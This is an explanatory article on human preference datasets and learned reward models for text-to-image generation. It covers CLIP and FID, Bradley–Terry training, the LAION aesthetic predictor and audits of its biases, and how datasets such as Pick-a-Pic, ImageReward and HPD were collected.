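# Human preference datasets and learned reward models for text-to-image generation

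## What is a reward model for generated images, and what is it used for?

A reward model for text-to-image generation is a trained function that takes a generated image, usually together with its prompt (the text from which the generator made it), and returns a number meant to track human preference. Developers ask people to judge generated images, fit the function to those judgments, and then use its scores where collecting new human judgments would be too expensive or too slow. The approach followed similar work on language models, and its best-known early examples, PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS), all date from 2023. Reward models have since become standard, and Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, call them "a core component of modern text-to-image systems".

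### How one prompt yields many images

Most openly available generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and a neural network removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. In training, the network receives images with noise added and has to predict that noise. The training penalises the squared error of the prediction and does not measure whether a person would like the result. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation this takes by running the process on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. They also used a mechanism called cross-attention to let the prompt guide the image. At each step, every region of the partly formed image draws information from the words of the prompt, weighted by how relevant the network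 computes each word to be.

Image generation software starts from random noise. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, show that the same prompt with different starting noise can produce drastically different pictures. When they asked for a man's reflection in a side-view mirror, one starting point produced a face in the mirror and another produced a man from behind with no reflection. A request for four dogs on a street once produced three. They attribute this to the interaction of noise and prompt in the earliest steps, which largely determine which part of the picture corresponds to which words, so some noise suits a given prompt better than other noise. People who generate several images and keep one are manually compensating for this variation.

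### CLIP, BLIP and vision-language models

Developers rarely build a reward model from nothing. They start from a network that already relates images to text.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most influential of these, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction in space. For each batch of N matched pairs, training computes the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of all N × N combinations of image and text, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The trained network gives a similarity score for any image and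 any text, but it compares them only after reducing each to a single vector.

BLIP (Li et al., 2022), from Salesforce, combines image and text earlier than CLIP does. Li and colleagues trained it on a matching task close to CLIP's, on deciding whether a text belongs to an image, and on writing captions. For the second task, the text encoder has cross-attention layers, so it can draw on separate parts of the image while it processes the words. To address the poor quality of web captions, they also used one copy of the network to write new captions for web images and another to remove any caption, old or new, that did not match its image.

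A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) breaks it down into a language model, a visual encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a mechanism that lets the language model attend to those vectors. Because the model accepts instructions, it can describe an image, answer a question about it, or state which of two images is better. A developer can also replace the text output with a single number, so that the network works like any other reward model.

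### Why earlier automatic measures fall short

Researchers had automatic measures for generated images long before they had reward models. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to evaluate GANs, an older family of generators. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The Inception image classifier converts each image into a vector of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets' means and covariances are. A lower score is better. FID needs many images, so it cannot identify a single good one. It also doesn't use the prompts, so shuffling the generated images among them, such that a request for a bicycle returned a horse, would not change the score.

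FID also ranks generators differently from people. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), more than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses on 41 generators. They found the images from diffusion models the most realistic, while FID ranked those generators lower. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, compared nine versions of text-to-image generators and found a correlation of −0.900 between the win rates implied by FID and those from human raters, so the two rankings were almost reversed. They suspect the guidance scale, a setting they deliberately varied across the nine. High guidance gives vivid images, which people tend to like but which look less like ordinary photographs. If so, the −0.900 partly reflects that one setting. Across six separately developed generators, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, found a correlation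 of 0.09, or almost no relation. FID is still the most popular measure of its kind, according to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026).

CLIP similarity does use the prompt. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for evaluating image captions. The score is the rescaled cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector, and averaging it over a collection gives a score for a whole system. For generated images, it measures only how well the image matches the text. Two pictures may both fit the prompt "female portrait photo" while one of them has a mangled hand, and little in CLIP's training would lead it to score them differently. On the test set of Xu and colleagues, CLIP gave the image people preferred the higher score in 54.8% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

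CLIP is a crude measure even of how well an image matches its description. Su and colleagues tested it by pairing each image with one true and one false description. When the two descriptions had the same things in different arrangements, CLIP scored the true one higher only 55.4% of the time, and on a test of spatial positions only 48.9%. It did far better, at 89.9%, when the false description only added something extra.

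### From judgments to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A reward model can learn from several kinds of judgment, including absolute ratings, where a person gives each image a score. Kirstain and colleagues describe one dataset of these, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which holds almost 200,000 ratings. A developer can train a model directly on such ratings by penalising the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. However, people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5.

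Pairwise comparison avoids this because annotators only choose the better of two images for the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. However, their choice doesn't show whether either image is good. A ranking orders several images and can be broken down into pairs. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 comparisons.

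To turn choices into numbers, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For images A and B with scores sA and sB,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB))).

Suppose A scores 1.9 and B scores 1.2. The gap is 0.7, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)) is about 0.67, so the model predicts that A wins about 67% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

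Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to people's choices. The reward model scores both images in a pair, the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 0.7, the loss is about 0.40 if the person chose A and 1.10 if the person chose B. Over many pairs, adjusting the model to reduce this loss widens the gap where people agree and keeps it small where they disagree.

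The formula uses a single score for each image, so if A scores 0.7 higher than B and B scores 0.7 higher than C, A must score 1.4 higher than C. The formula then predicts that people will prefer A to C about 80% of the time, whether or not real people are that consistent. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes nothing. The comparisons therefore determine the relative scores of images for the same prompt, but not how an image for a cat prompt scores relative to one for a castle prompt.

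### Four uses, four demands

Developers use the scores to filter training data, to pick the best of several images, to rank generators and to train new ones.

Filtering means scoring a large collection and discarding whatever falls below a threshold. This requires comparable scores for unrelated images, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure, so absolute ratings suit filtering better. Many of the images may be photographs with poor captions or none, and for these a developer may prefer an aesthetic predictor, which rates visual appeal without using a prompt. The scorer must also be efficient enough to run on millions of files.

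In best-of-n selection, a system generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, especially at the top. The candidates are hard to compare because they often come from the same generator and look alike. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompts, and used PickScore to select the best. Human raters preferred the selected image to a random image from the plain prompt in 71.4% of cases. Models that score one image at a time have an advantage here because they need fewer evaluations. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that comparing every pair among G candidates takes G(G − 1)/2 evaluations, which for 100 images is 4,950 instead of 100.

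To rank generators, researchers give each one the same prompts and compare the average scores of their images. Averaging largely cancels out errors on single images and arbitrary differences in score level between prompts, but not systematic bias. If a reward model favours saturated colour, generators with saturated output will rank higher, and using more prompts will not correct the error.

Training a generator asks the most. The developer adjusts the generator to raise its expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the original:

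maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator),

where r(x, c) is the reward for image x and prompt c, KL measures how far the new generator's distribution of images has moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Some methods, among them the one that Xu and colleagues propose, also pass gradients back through the reward model into the generator, so small changes to an image have to produce informative changes in the score. More seriously, training moves the generator towards whatever scores well, including kinds of image that no annotator ever saw.

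*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare images without knowing which generator made them. When this reward alone was used to train a generator, it kept rising after the images had stopped improving, a problem known as over-optimisation. Combined with checks on prompt content and known faults, the reward helped raise the Arena Elo rating of the generator FLUX.2-dev by 69 points, which means the trained version would be expected to win about 60% of votes against the original.

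### Two ways to test a scorer

Pairwise accuracy is the share of compared pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred image higher. Researchers compute it on held-out human judgments, which they did not use in training. Model-level correlation measures how closely a ranking of generators by average score matches the ranking by human judges, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. A reward model can have a very high model-level correlation and still do badly on the comparisons that best-of-n selection depends on. In this invented example, three generators each make two images for one prompt.

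| Generator | Image | People's mark out of 10 | Scorer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 2.0 |
| P | 2 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Q | 1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |

People's average marks for the three generators are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, and the scorer's averages are 2.1, 1.1 and 0.2, so both rank the generators in the same order. But within each generator the scorer ranks the worse image higher, so anyone who used it to choose between two images from P would pick the wrong one. Its pairwise accuracy over all 15 possible pairs is still 80%, because it correctly orders all 12 of the easy pairs from different generators and none of the three pairs from the same generator. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the images in each pair were.

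Real scorers show a milder form of the same gap. On prompts from real users, ImageReward ranked six generators in exactly the same order as people did, but it favoured the preferred image in only 65.1% of test pairs. The ranking was not a demanding test, because Xu and colleagues compared only six generators and one of them, CogView 2, was far behind the rest. Kirstain and colleagues used 45 combinations of generator and guidance setting. PickScore's ratings of these correlated with real users' ratings at 0.790, and its pairwise accuracy was 70.5%. A version of CLIP had a correlation of 0.313 and an accuracy of 60.8%. Random guessing scored 56.8% on this pairwise test, rather than the usual 50%, because users could declare ties and the researchers awarded half a point when either the user or the model, but not both, called one.

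## How do aesthetic predictors rate an image, and whose taste do they carry?

Aesthetic predictors do not use the prompt, so they cannot measure whether an image shows what the user asked for. The best-known one comes from LAION, a nonprofit that releases open datasets. LAION trained it mainly on photographs that hobbyists had rated in online contests years before people could generate images from text.

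### AVA: votes from a photography contest

*AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) contains about 255,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, where members enter photographs in themed contests and rate each other's entries from 1 to 10. For the "Skyscape" contest, members had to make the sky their subject, and the three entries with the highest average ratings won ribbons. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210. Most photographs have an average rating close to 5.5.

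The voters knew a lot about photography. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, examined the 2.9 million comments members had left on the photographs and found that 77% included at least one technical word, such as "exposure" or "lighting". Members scored each photograph as an entry to a themed contest, and the theme affected the scores. Entries for "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" averaged about 4.8, among the lowest of any contest. The same score may therefore mean different things in different contests.

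AVA keeps all the votes for each photograph, so Murray and colleagues could study disagreement. Among photographs with similar averages, those with widely spread votes tended to have unusual styles or subjects, while those with closely grouped votes were more conventional. One entry for a contest called "Faceless" had an ordinary average of 5.46, but its votes had a standard deviation of about 2.3 marks (a variance of 5.27), compared with less than 1.4 for roughly half the photographs in AVA. The comments suggest that many voters found the picture funny and others found it rude. The average alone would not distinguish it from a dull photograph that everyone gave a 5 or a 6.

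Murray and colleagues reached this conclusion by looking through the photographs, without separately measuring how unconventional each one was. Of the 20 contests with the lowest variance, 11 had no set theme, so some of the disagreement in themed contests was probably about whether an entry fitted the theme rather than about taste.

### NIMA: predicting all the votes

Most earlier predictors either sorted photographs into good and bad or estimated the average mark. *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) trained a network to predict the full distribution of votes. It started from image classifiers already trained to recognise objects and replaced their last layer with one that has ten outputs, one for each mark. A softmax function turns these outputs into shares that add up to 1. The predicted average is the sum of each mark multiplied by its share, and the predicted spread is calculated from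 the same shares.

Classifiers usually train with a loss called cross-entropy, which treats the ten marks as unrelated categories. If everyone gave a photograph a 5, cross-entropy depends only on the share that the network predicts for 5, and it makes no difference whether the rest goes to 6 or to 10. Talebi and Milanfar used the earth mover's distance instead, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other:

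EMD(p, q) = [ (1/N) · Σₖ |CDFp(k) − CDFq(k)|^r ]^(1/r)

Here p is the real distribution of votes, q is the predicted one, N is the number of possible marks (ten), and the sum runs over all of them. CDF(k) is the share of votes at mark k or below. They set r to 2.

Suppose every voter gives a photograph a 5. Two predictions both put 60% of the votes on 5, but one puts the remaining 40% on 6 and the other on 10. Their cumulative shares are as follows.

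| Share of votes at or below | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near miss (40% on 6) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Far miss (40% on 10) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The near miss differs from the real votes in one column, by 0.4, so its loss is √(0.16/10), or about 0.13. The far miss differs by 0.4 in five columns, so its loss is √(5 × 0.16/10), or about 0.28. Cross-entropy would be 0.51 for both.

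Talebi and Milanfar also noted that a model trained on AVA typically gives scores close to 5.5, because so many of the dataset's photographs have an average rating of about 5.5.

### The LAION predictor

LAION wanted to find the attractive images among the billions it had from the web. In *LAION-AESTHETICS*, its founder Schuhmann (2022) describes the predictor it built to estimate the answer to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

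The predictor is a very small network that takes an image's CLIP vector, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results, along with a constant:

score = w · e + b,

where e is the CLIP vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training changes only w and b, to bring the scores closer to people's ratings. This makes the predictor cheap enough to run on billions of images, but it can only use information that CLIP's vector already contains. It also amounts to choosing one direction in CLIP's space and calling images more beautiful the further they lie along it. The later version stacks several linear layers, which is mathematically equivalent to using one.

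The first version learned from 5,000 ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, according to Schuhmann, although LAION gives the number as 4,000 on its project page. Volunteers in online AI-art communities generated and rated the images using a bot on the chat platform Discord. LAION used this version to select about 120 million web images with scores above 7 and about 8 million with scores above 8.

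For the second version, Schuhmann used a larger release of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, with 176,000 ratings, and added AVA and LAION-Logos, a set of rated logos that LAION had collected so that the predictor would handle images containing text better. He tried several networks more complex than a linear model, and some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He chose the linear model anyway because he thought it put the most appealing images at the top when he used it to sort LAION's collection.

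LAION then scored the 2.37 billion images with English captions and released every image above a series of thresholds.

| Minimum score | Images | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The scores are so tightly clustered that raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images that passed at 5. The first version gave about 2.5% of the English-captioned images a score above 7, while the second gave only 0.03% a score of 6.5 or more, so a score means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

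Schuhmann reports that the developers of the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on images that the predictor scored 5 or higher. That cutoff excluded about three quarters of the English-captioned images.

### What passes the 6.5 threshold

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined which images the second version scores highly. They used three collections: the 1.2 billion web images that LAION had released with scores of at least 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. In each collection, they compared images that scored at least 6.5 with the rest, because researchers often use that score as the cut-off for high quality.

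The high-scoring web images came more often from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. To study who appears in them, Taylor and colleagues calculated whether each word describing a group of people appeared in the captions of high-scoring images more or less often than chance would predict. Words for women were the most over-represented, with 15,706 captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected, and "gay" or "gays" occurred in only 102 captions. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, and words for Jews and Muslims were under-represented.

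These results describe captions, which often leave out what the writer takes for granted. Taylor and colleagues note, for example, that captions rarely mention the race of white people. The results also cover only the top 625,000 images, compared with images that had already scored at least 4.5, so they do not show whether the threshold of 5 that shaped Stable Diffusion's training data had the same effect.

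Only 177 of the Metropolitan Museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of them. The table shows some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
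| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western and Japanese art above art from the rest of the world, and they connect this to a long history of judging art by Western tastes. They acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may be part of the explanation, and their figures suggest that it is a large part. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, has the lowest median score of any department. European sculpture and decorative arts score almost exactly the same as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.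 These departments hold many statues, vessels and other objects, and a photograph of a vase on a plain background may score poorly wherever the vase came from. A fairer test would compare only paintings from different cultures.

WikiArt comes closer to that, although its artists are mostly Western. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that reached 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. One of Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107 did, but 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard passed. Cortès and Blanchard both painted city streets, and they may account for much of the apparent advantage of cityscapes. About 12% of cityscapes passed, but if WikiArt classes all of these two artists' works as cityscapes, the rate for other artists' cityscapes is about 4%, the same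 as for landscapes.

The predictor seems to favour conventional pictures of recognisable scenes and people. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it measures photorealism rather than beauty, but their results do not quite fit that description. Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89 and Realist ones 5.87, and the museum's photographs scored lower than its European paintings.

### Can the raters explain the scores?

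To find out where these patterns came from, Taylor and colleagues traced how LAION made the predictor. They used LAION's announcement, the code, the datasets and an unlisted ten-minute video by Schuhmann, which they found by searching LAION's Discord server.

About 60% of the training images came from AVA, 34% from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions and 6% from LAION-Logos. The AVA voters used an English-language website between 2002 and 2012, when less than a third of the world's population was online. The ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came from 294 people, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of them. According to the dataset's documentation, these people were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably from the United States and Europe, whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric" images. Only 18 volunteers rated LAION-Logos.

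Schuhmann's own taste also shaped the result. In the video, he says that he weighted the three datasets equally because that looked best to him, and that he chose the network by visual inspection.

He also lost information when he combined the ratings. The predictor learned only the average mark for each AVA photograph, not how much voters disagreed about entries such as "Faceless". Most images in the other two datasets have just one rating, so a single volunteer's opinion could count about as much in training as the average of 210 votes. He also put AVA marks, which depend on the contest theme, on the same scale as volunteers' ratings, which had no theme. Taylor and colleagues point out that this could lead the predictor to mark down images with a gloomy mood, whatever their quality.

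This evidence makes it plausible that the predictor reproduces the taste of a fairly narrow group, but it does not establish the cause. Nobody surveyed the raters, so their nationality, gender and background are largely guesses. Taylor and colleagues interpret the caption results as reflecting a male gaze. The voting in AVA seems to fit that interpretation, since four of the five contests with the most votes per photograph involved nudes or lingerie. But vote counts only show what members chose to vote on, not how highly they rated it.

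CLIP is another possible source of the disparity. The predictor scores each image from its CLIP vector, so associations that CLIP learned from web captions could affect the scores even if the raters were representative. Retraining the final layer on different people's ratings, with CLIP unchanged, would help to separate the two explanations, as would training it on each of the three datasets alone. Taylor and colleagues did neither, and they quote the anthropologist Nick Seaver's warning that audits cannot conclusively explain how a disparity came about.

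### How the scores compare with people's ratings

The audit also had no human ratings of the images it scored, so it could not test whether people would disagree with the predictor. In a small study for her master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) asked online participants to rate how much they liked 20 images of buildings, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared their average ratings with the predictor's scores.

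The predictor's scores explained 24% of the variation in people's ratings (a correlation of about 0.49). People rated some buildings very high or very low, but the predictor's scores all fell between 4.4 and 6.2, which matches what Talebi and Milanfar observed in models trained on AVA. On the fitted line, people's ratings rose by about 1.8 points for each point the predictor's score rose, although with 20 images the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.4. Bunched scores can still rank images correctly, but small errors can easily change which images pass a fixed threshold.

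Offerman also tested whether LAION should have asked a different question. She found no significant difference when she asked how "aesthetic" the images were instead of how much people liked them, and pairwise comparison gave broadly similar results. Her study had few participants and used only pictures of buildings. Architects usually design buildings to please most people, so more divisive images might have produced different results.

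Newer predictors have moved away from both CLIP vectors and contest votes. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) introduces ERNIE-Image-Aes, an aesthetic predictor built to select training data for Baidu's own image generator. It is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Baidu collected the judgments through Swiss tournaments, in which an annotator chooses the more attractive of two images and each new round pairs images with similar records, so most comparisons are between images of similar quality. Each annotator completed a separate tournament because Baidu found that mixing several people's choices in one tournament gave inconsistent results.

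Baidu tested four predictors on 1,000 images it had chosen, about half of them photographs and the rest mainly illustrations, anime, posters and other web images. The rank correlation between predictor scores and human judgments was 0.29 for the LAION predictor, 0.43 for the more recent ArtiMuse, 0.45 for UniPercept, also more recent, and 0.74 for ERNIE-Image-Aes.

Baidu designed the test, chose the images and recruited the annotators, and it used the same kind of screening and tournament as for its in-house labels. This gave its own predictor a large advantage. Baidu's explanation for the LAION predictor's poor result is also doubtful. Baidu argues that the predictor overrates AI-generated images and anime because its training data came from AI-art communities, but by Taylor and colleagues' count, about 60% of that data was AVA photographs. Baidu's evidence for the bias itself is a handful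 of images it picked as illustrations.

The annotators for the test had professional backgrounds in art, design and photography, and many had ties to Chinese institutions such as the Central Academy of Fine Arts in Beijing. They all first had to pass Baidu's exam of aesthetic judgment. The 0.74 therefore measures agreement with people whose taste Baidu had already approved, and a predictor trained to match them should do well.

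## How are preferences between generated images collected?

Researchers collect preferences mainly by recording the choices of people who are generating images for their own purposes, or by recruiting annotators to compare images made from other people's prompts. Users judging their own images know what they wanted, but researchers can give recruited annotators instructions and check their work.

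Most of the well-known reward models are based on six datasets. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first Human Preference Dataset (HPD v1). *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same group, introduced HPD v2, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced HPDv3. Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic, Xu and colleagues built the dataset for ImageReward, and Ban and colleagues used votes from the Arena leaderboard.

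| Dataset | Who judges | Who wrote the prompts | Source of the images | Form of the answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 2,659 Discord users | The same users | Stable Diffusion | Best of two to four | 25,205 choices |
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 web app users | The same users | Stable Diffusion and variants | Better of two, or a tie | 583,747 training comparisons |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | Discord users | Stable Diffusion | Ratings, then a ranking of four to nine | 136,892 pairs |
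| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | Discord users (rewritten by ChatGPT) and caption writers | Nine generators and photographs | Ranking of four in training, nine or ten in testing | 798,090 pairs |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | HPD v2's sources, a vision-language model and Midjourney users | 16 generators and photographs | Better of two, or best of four | 1.17 million pairs |
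| Arena votes | Visitors to the site | Visitors to the site | More than 100 generators | Vote between two | About 5 million votes |

### Users judging their own images

For HPD v1, Wu and colleagues used choices that people had already made on a Discord server for Stable Diffusion. Users sent prompts to a bot, which usually replied with four images. A user who liked one could send it back with the prompt to get refined versions. These messages followed a fixed format, so Wu and colleagues could automatically extract each prompt, its images and the user's choice from the downloaded chat history. They excluded pictures uploaded by users and removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable images with the bot's detector. No user contributed more than 267 choices.

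This method is cheap, but picking one image from four shows only that it beat the other three, not how those three compare. The 25,205 choices therefore yield about 73,600 pairs. Users were also choosing an image to refine, which may not have been the one that already looked best. Anyone who disliked all four had no reason to send one back, so the data probably underrepresents the bot's worst results.

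Kirstain and colleagues built a web app to collect preferences. A user writes a prompt, and the app shows two images. The user picks one or declares a tie. When the user picks one, the app keeps it, replaces the other with a new image and asks again. This continues until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing two images and four images, both without a tie option. Showing two images and allowing ties kept users more engaged and led to more agreement between raters.

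Pick-a-Pic recruited users through social media and required them to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. It banned people who made judgments unreasonably fast, ran several copies of the app at once or generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It also limited each user to 1,000 interactions, although it raised the limit over time. The paper acknowledges that some users may still have judged carelessly.

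The main advantage of having users judge images generated from their own prompts is that they know what the prompts leave out. Someone who types "female portrait photo" may have a particular age, mood or setting in mind. A paid annotator sees only those three words and may prefer an image that the user would reject.

The disadvantage is repetition. Pick-a-Pic's training set has 37,523 distinct prompts, with an average of about 16 comparisons each, but the comparisons are unevenly distributed. Wu and colleagues found that the 4.7% of prompts used more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the comparisons. That is roughly 1,800 prompts with about 115 comparisons each. Consecutive comparisons also often share an image, because the winner stays on the screen. The dataset is therefore less varied than its size suggests. When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they compensated by giving less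 weight to comparisons whose prompts appeared more often.

To keep repetition out of the test set, they also selected 1,000 prompts, each by a different user, and divided them equally between a validation set and a test set. They took one comparison for each prompt and excluded all others with those prompts from training. If they had drawn test comparisons at random, about a third would have come from the heavily repeated prompts.

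The test set has only 500 comparisons, so an accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The users in the test set could also have contributed other prompts to the training set, so the test measures how well a reward model generalizes to new prompts, but not to new users.

### Annotators following instructions

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data annotation company. They took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what Discord users had made with Stable Diffusion. Many of its 1.8 million prompts are similar, so they used an algorithm to choose a varied sample. The algorithm converts each prompt into a vector, links it to the 150 most similar prompts in its group, and repeatedly selects prompts according to how many of their neighbours it has not yet chosen. The resulting sample had 10,000 prompts, each with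 four to nine images.

The annotators worked through each prompt in three stages:

1. They chose a category for the prompt and marked any problems, such as unclear intent or violent content.
2. They rated each image from 1 to 7 for its alignment with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. Fidelity covers errors such as a unicorn with two horns. For harmlessness, they ticked boxes for problems such as sexual content or psychological discomfort.
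3. They ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, with no more than two images in each.

Annotators ranked images by placing them in five slots, with at most two images per slot, so they had to distinguish between most images but also had to leave some tied. A set of nine images produced at least four ties, leaving at most 32 of the 36 pairwise comparisons usable. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's ratings.

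Before hiring annotators, Xu and colleagues tested how well each candidate agreed with the researchers and with other annotators. Inspectors then checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to another annotator. After two months, the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts.

Only one annotator ranked the images for each prompt, so the data can't show whether another person would have ranked them differently. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also chose the 466 test prompts from the work of annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers. This probably made the test labels more consistent, but it means ImageReward's test accuracy partly measures agreement with people who share the researchers' judgment.

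Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors for HPD v2, 50 as labelers and seven as quality checkers. Each applicant for a labeling job ranked 300 groups of images. The checkers repeated at least 10% of this work and compared each applicant's first choice with their own top two. Wu and colleagues set no fixed pass mark because preferences differ, so an applicant who often disagreed with the checkers could still get the job by explaining the decisions well. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of applicants and kept testing them afterwards. Labelers earned 20 yuan an hour and checkers 25.

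Wu and colleagues published the gender, age and education of the contractors, who were 32 women and 25 men. Of these, 37 were between 25 and 35. In their comparison of datasets, Wu and colleagues call the contractors experts, but elsewhere they describe them as average people with no special training in art. Far less is known about the users of Pick-a-Pic.

HPD v2 has so few labelers that each one has a large influence on the data. If the 50 labelers shared the training set equally, each ranked about 2,150 groups of four images, or about 12,900 comparisons, compared with about 133 for the average user in Pick-a-Pic's training set. Each training group in HPD v2 has only one ranking, so a reward model cannot separate one labeler's habits from a widely shared preference.

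Paid annotators may also misunderstand the prompts. Both ImageReward and HPD v2 gave annotators machine translations and suggested searching online for unfamiliar names. ImageReward's translations were in Chinese, and it told annotators that many prompts refer to Western culture and artists.

### The instructions are part of the data

An image can match the prompt but look bad, or look good but leave out something the user asked for. Users of Pick-a-Pic decide for themselves whether matching the prompt or looking good matters more, while researchers who hire annotators usually give them a rule for weighing the two.

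Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than alignment with the prompt, except when one image clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse in the other respects. Wu and colleagues went further, telling annotators to prefer the more attractive and realistic image even if the other fits the prompt better, and to rely on the prompt mainly when the images are otherwise similar. In one of their examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns. One image shows a cat with elf ears where the horns should be, and the other is blurred and badly distorted. Wu and colleagues rank the cat with elf ears higher.

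Annotators for HPDv3 are told to make an overall judgment based on qualities such as detail and artistry, and not to consider only how well the image matches the text (*HPSv3*, supplementary material).

Such rules make the labels more consistent, and many users would probably agree with them, but someone who needs an accurate picture of a two-horned cat would not. A reward model trained on these labels learns the researchers' trade-off as well as the annotators' taste, and the two can't be told apart from the final list of winners and losers.

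### Rewriting the prompts and adding generators

HPD v2 was also meant to correct two biases in the earlier datasets, the first of which was in the prompts. Stable Diffusion users had learned to add words they believed would improve the image. Wu and colleagues found that 28.5% of DiffusionDB's prompts include "artstation", the name of a website for artists, and about 15% include the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Such words affect a generator only if its training data associated them with particular pictures, so using them in a comparison puts generators without those associations at a disadvantage. Some prompts are also contradictory, such as one for a Renaissance oil painting that is also "hyperrealist", which leaves annotators unsure what would count as a good match.

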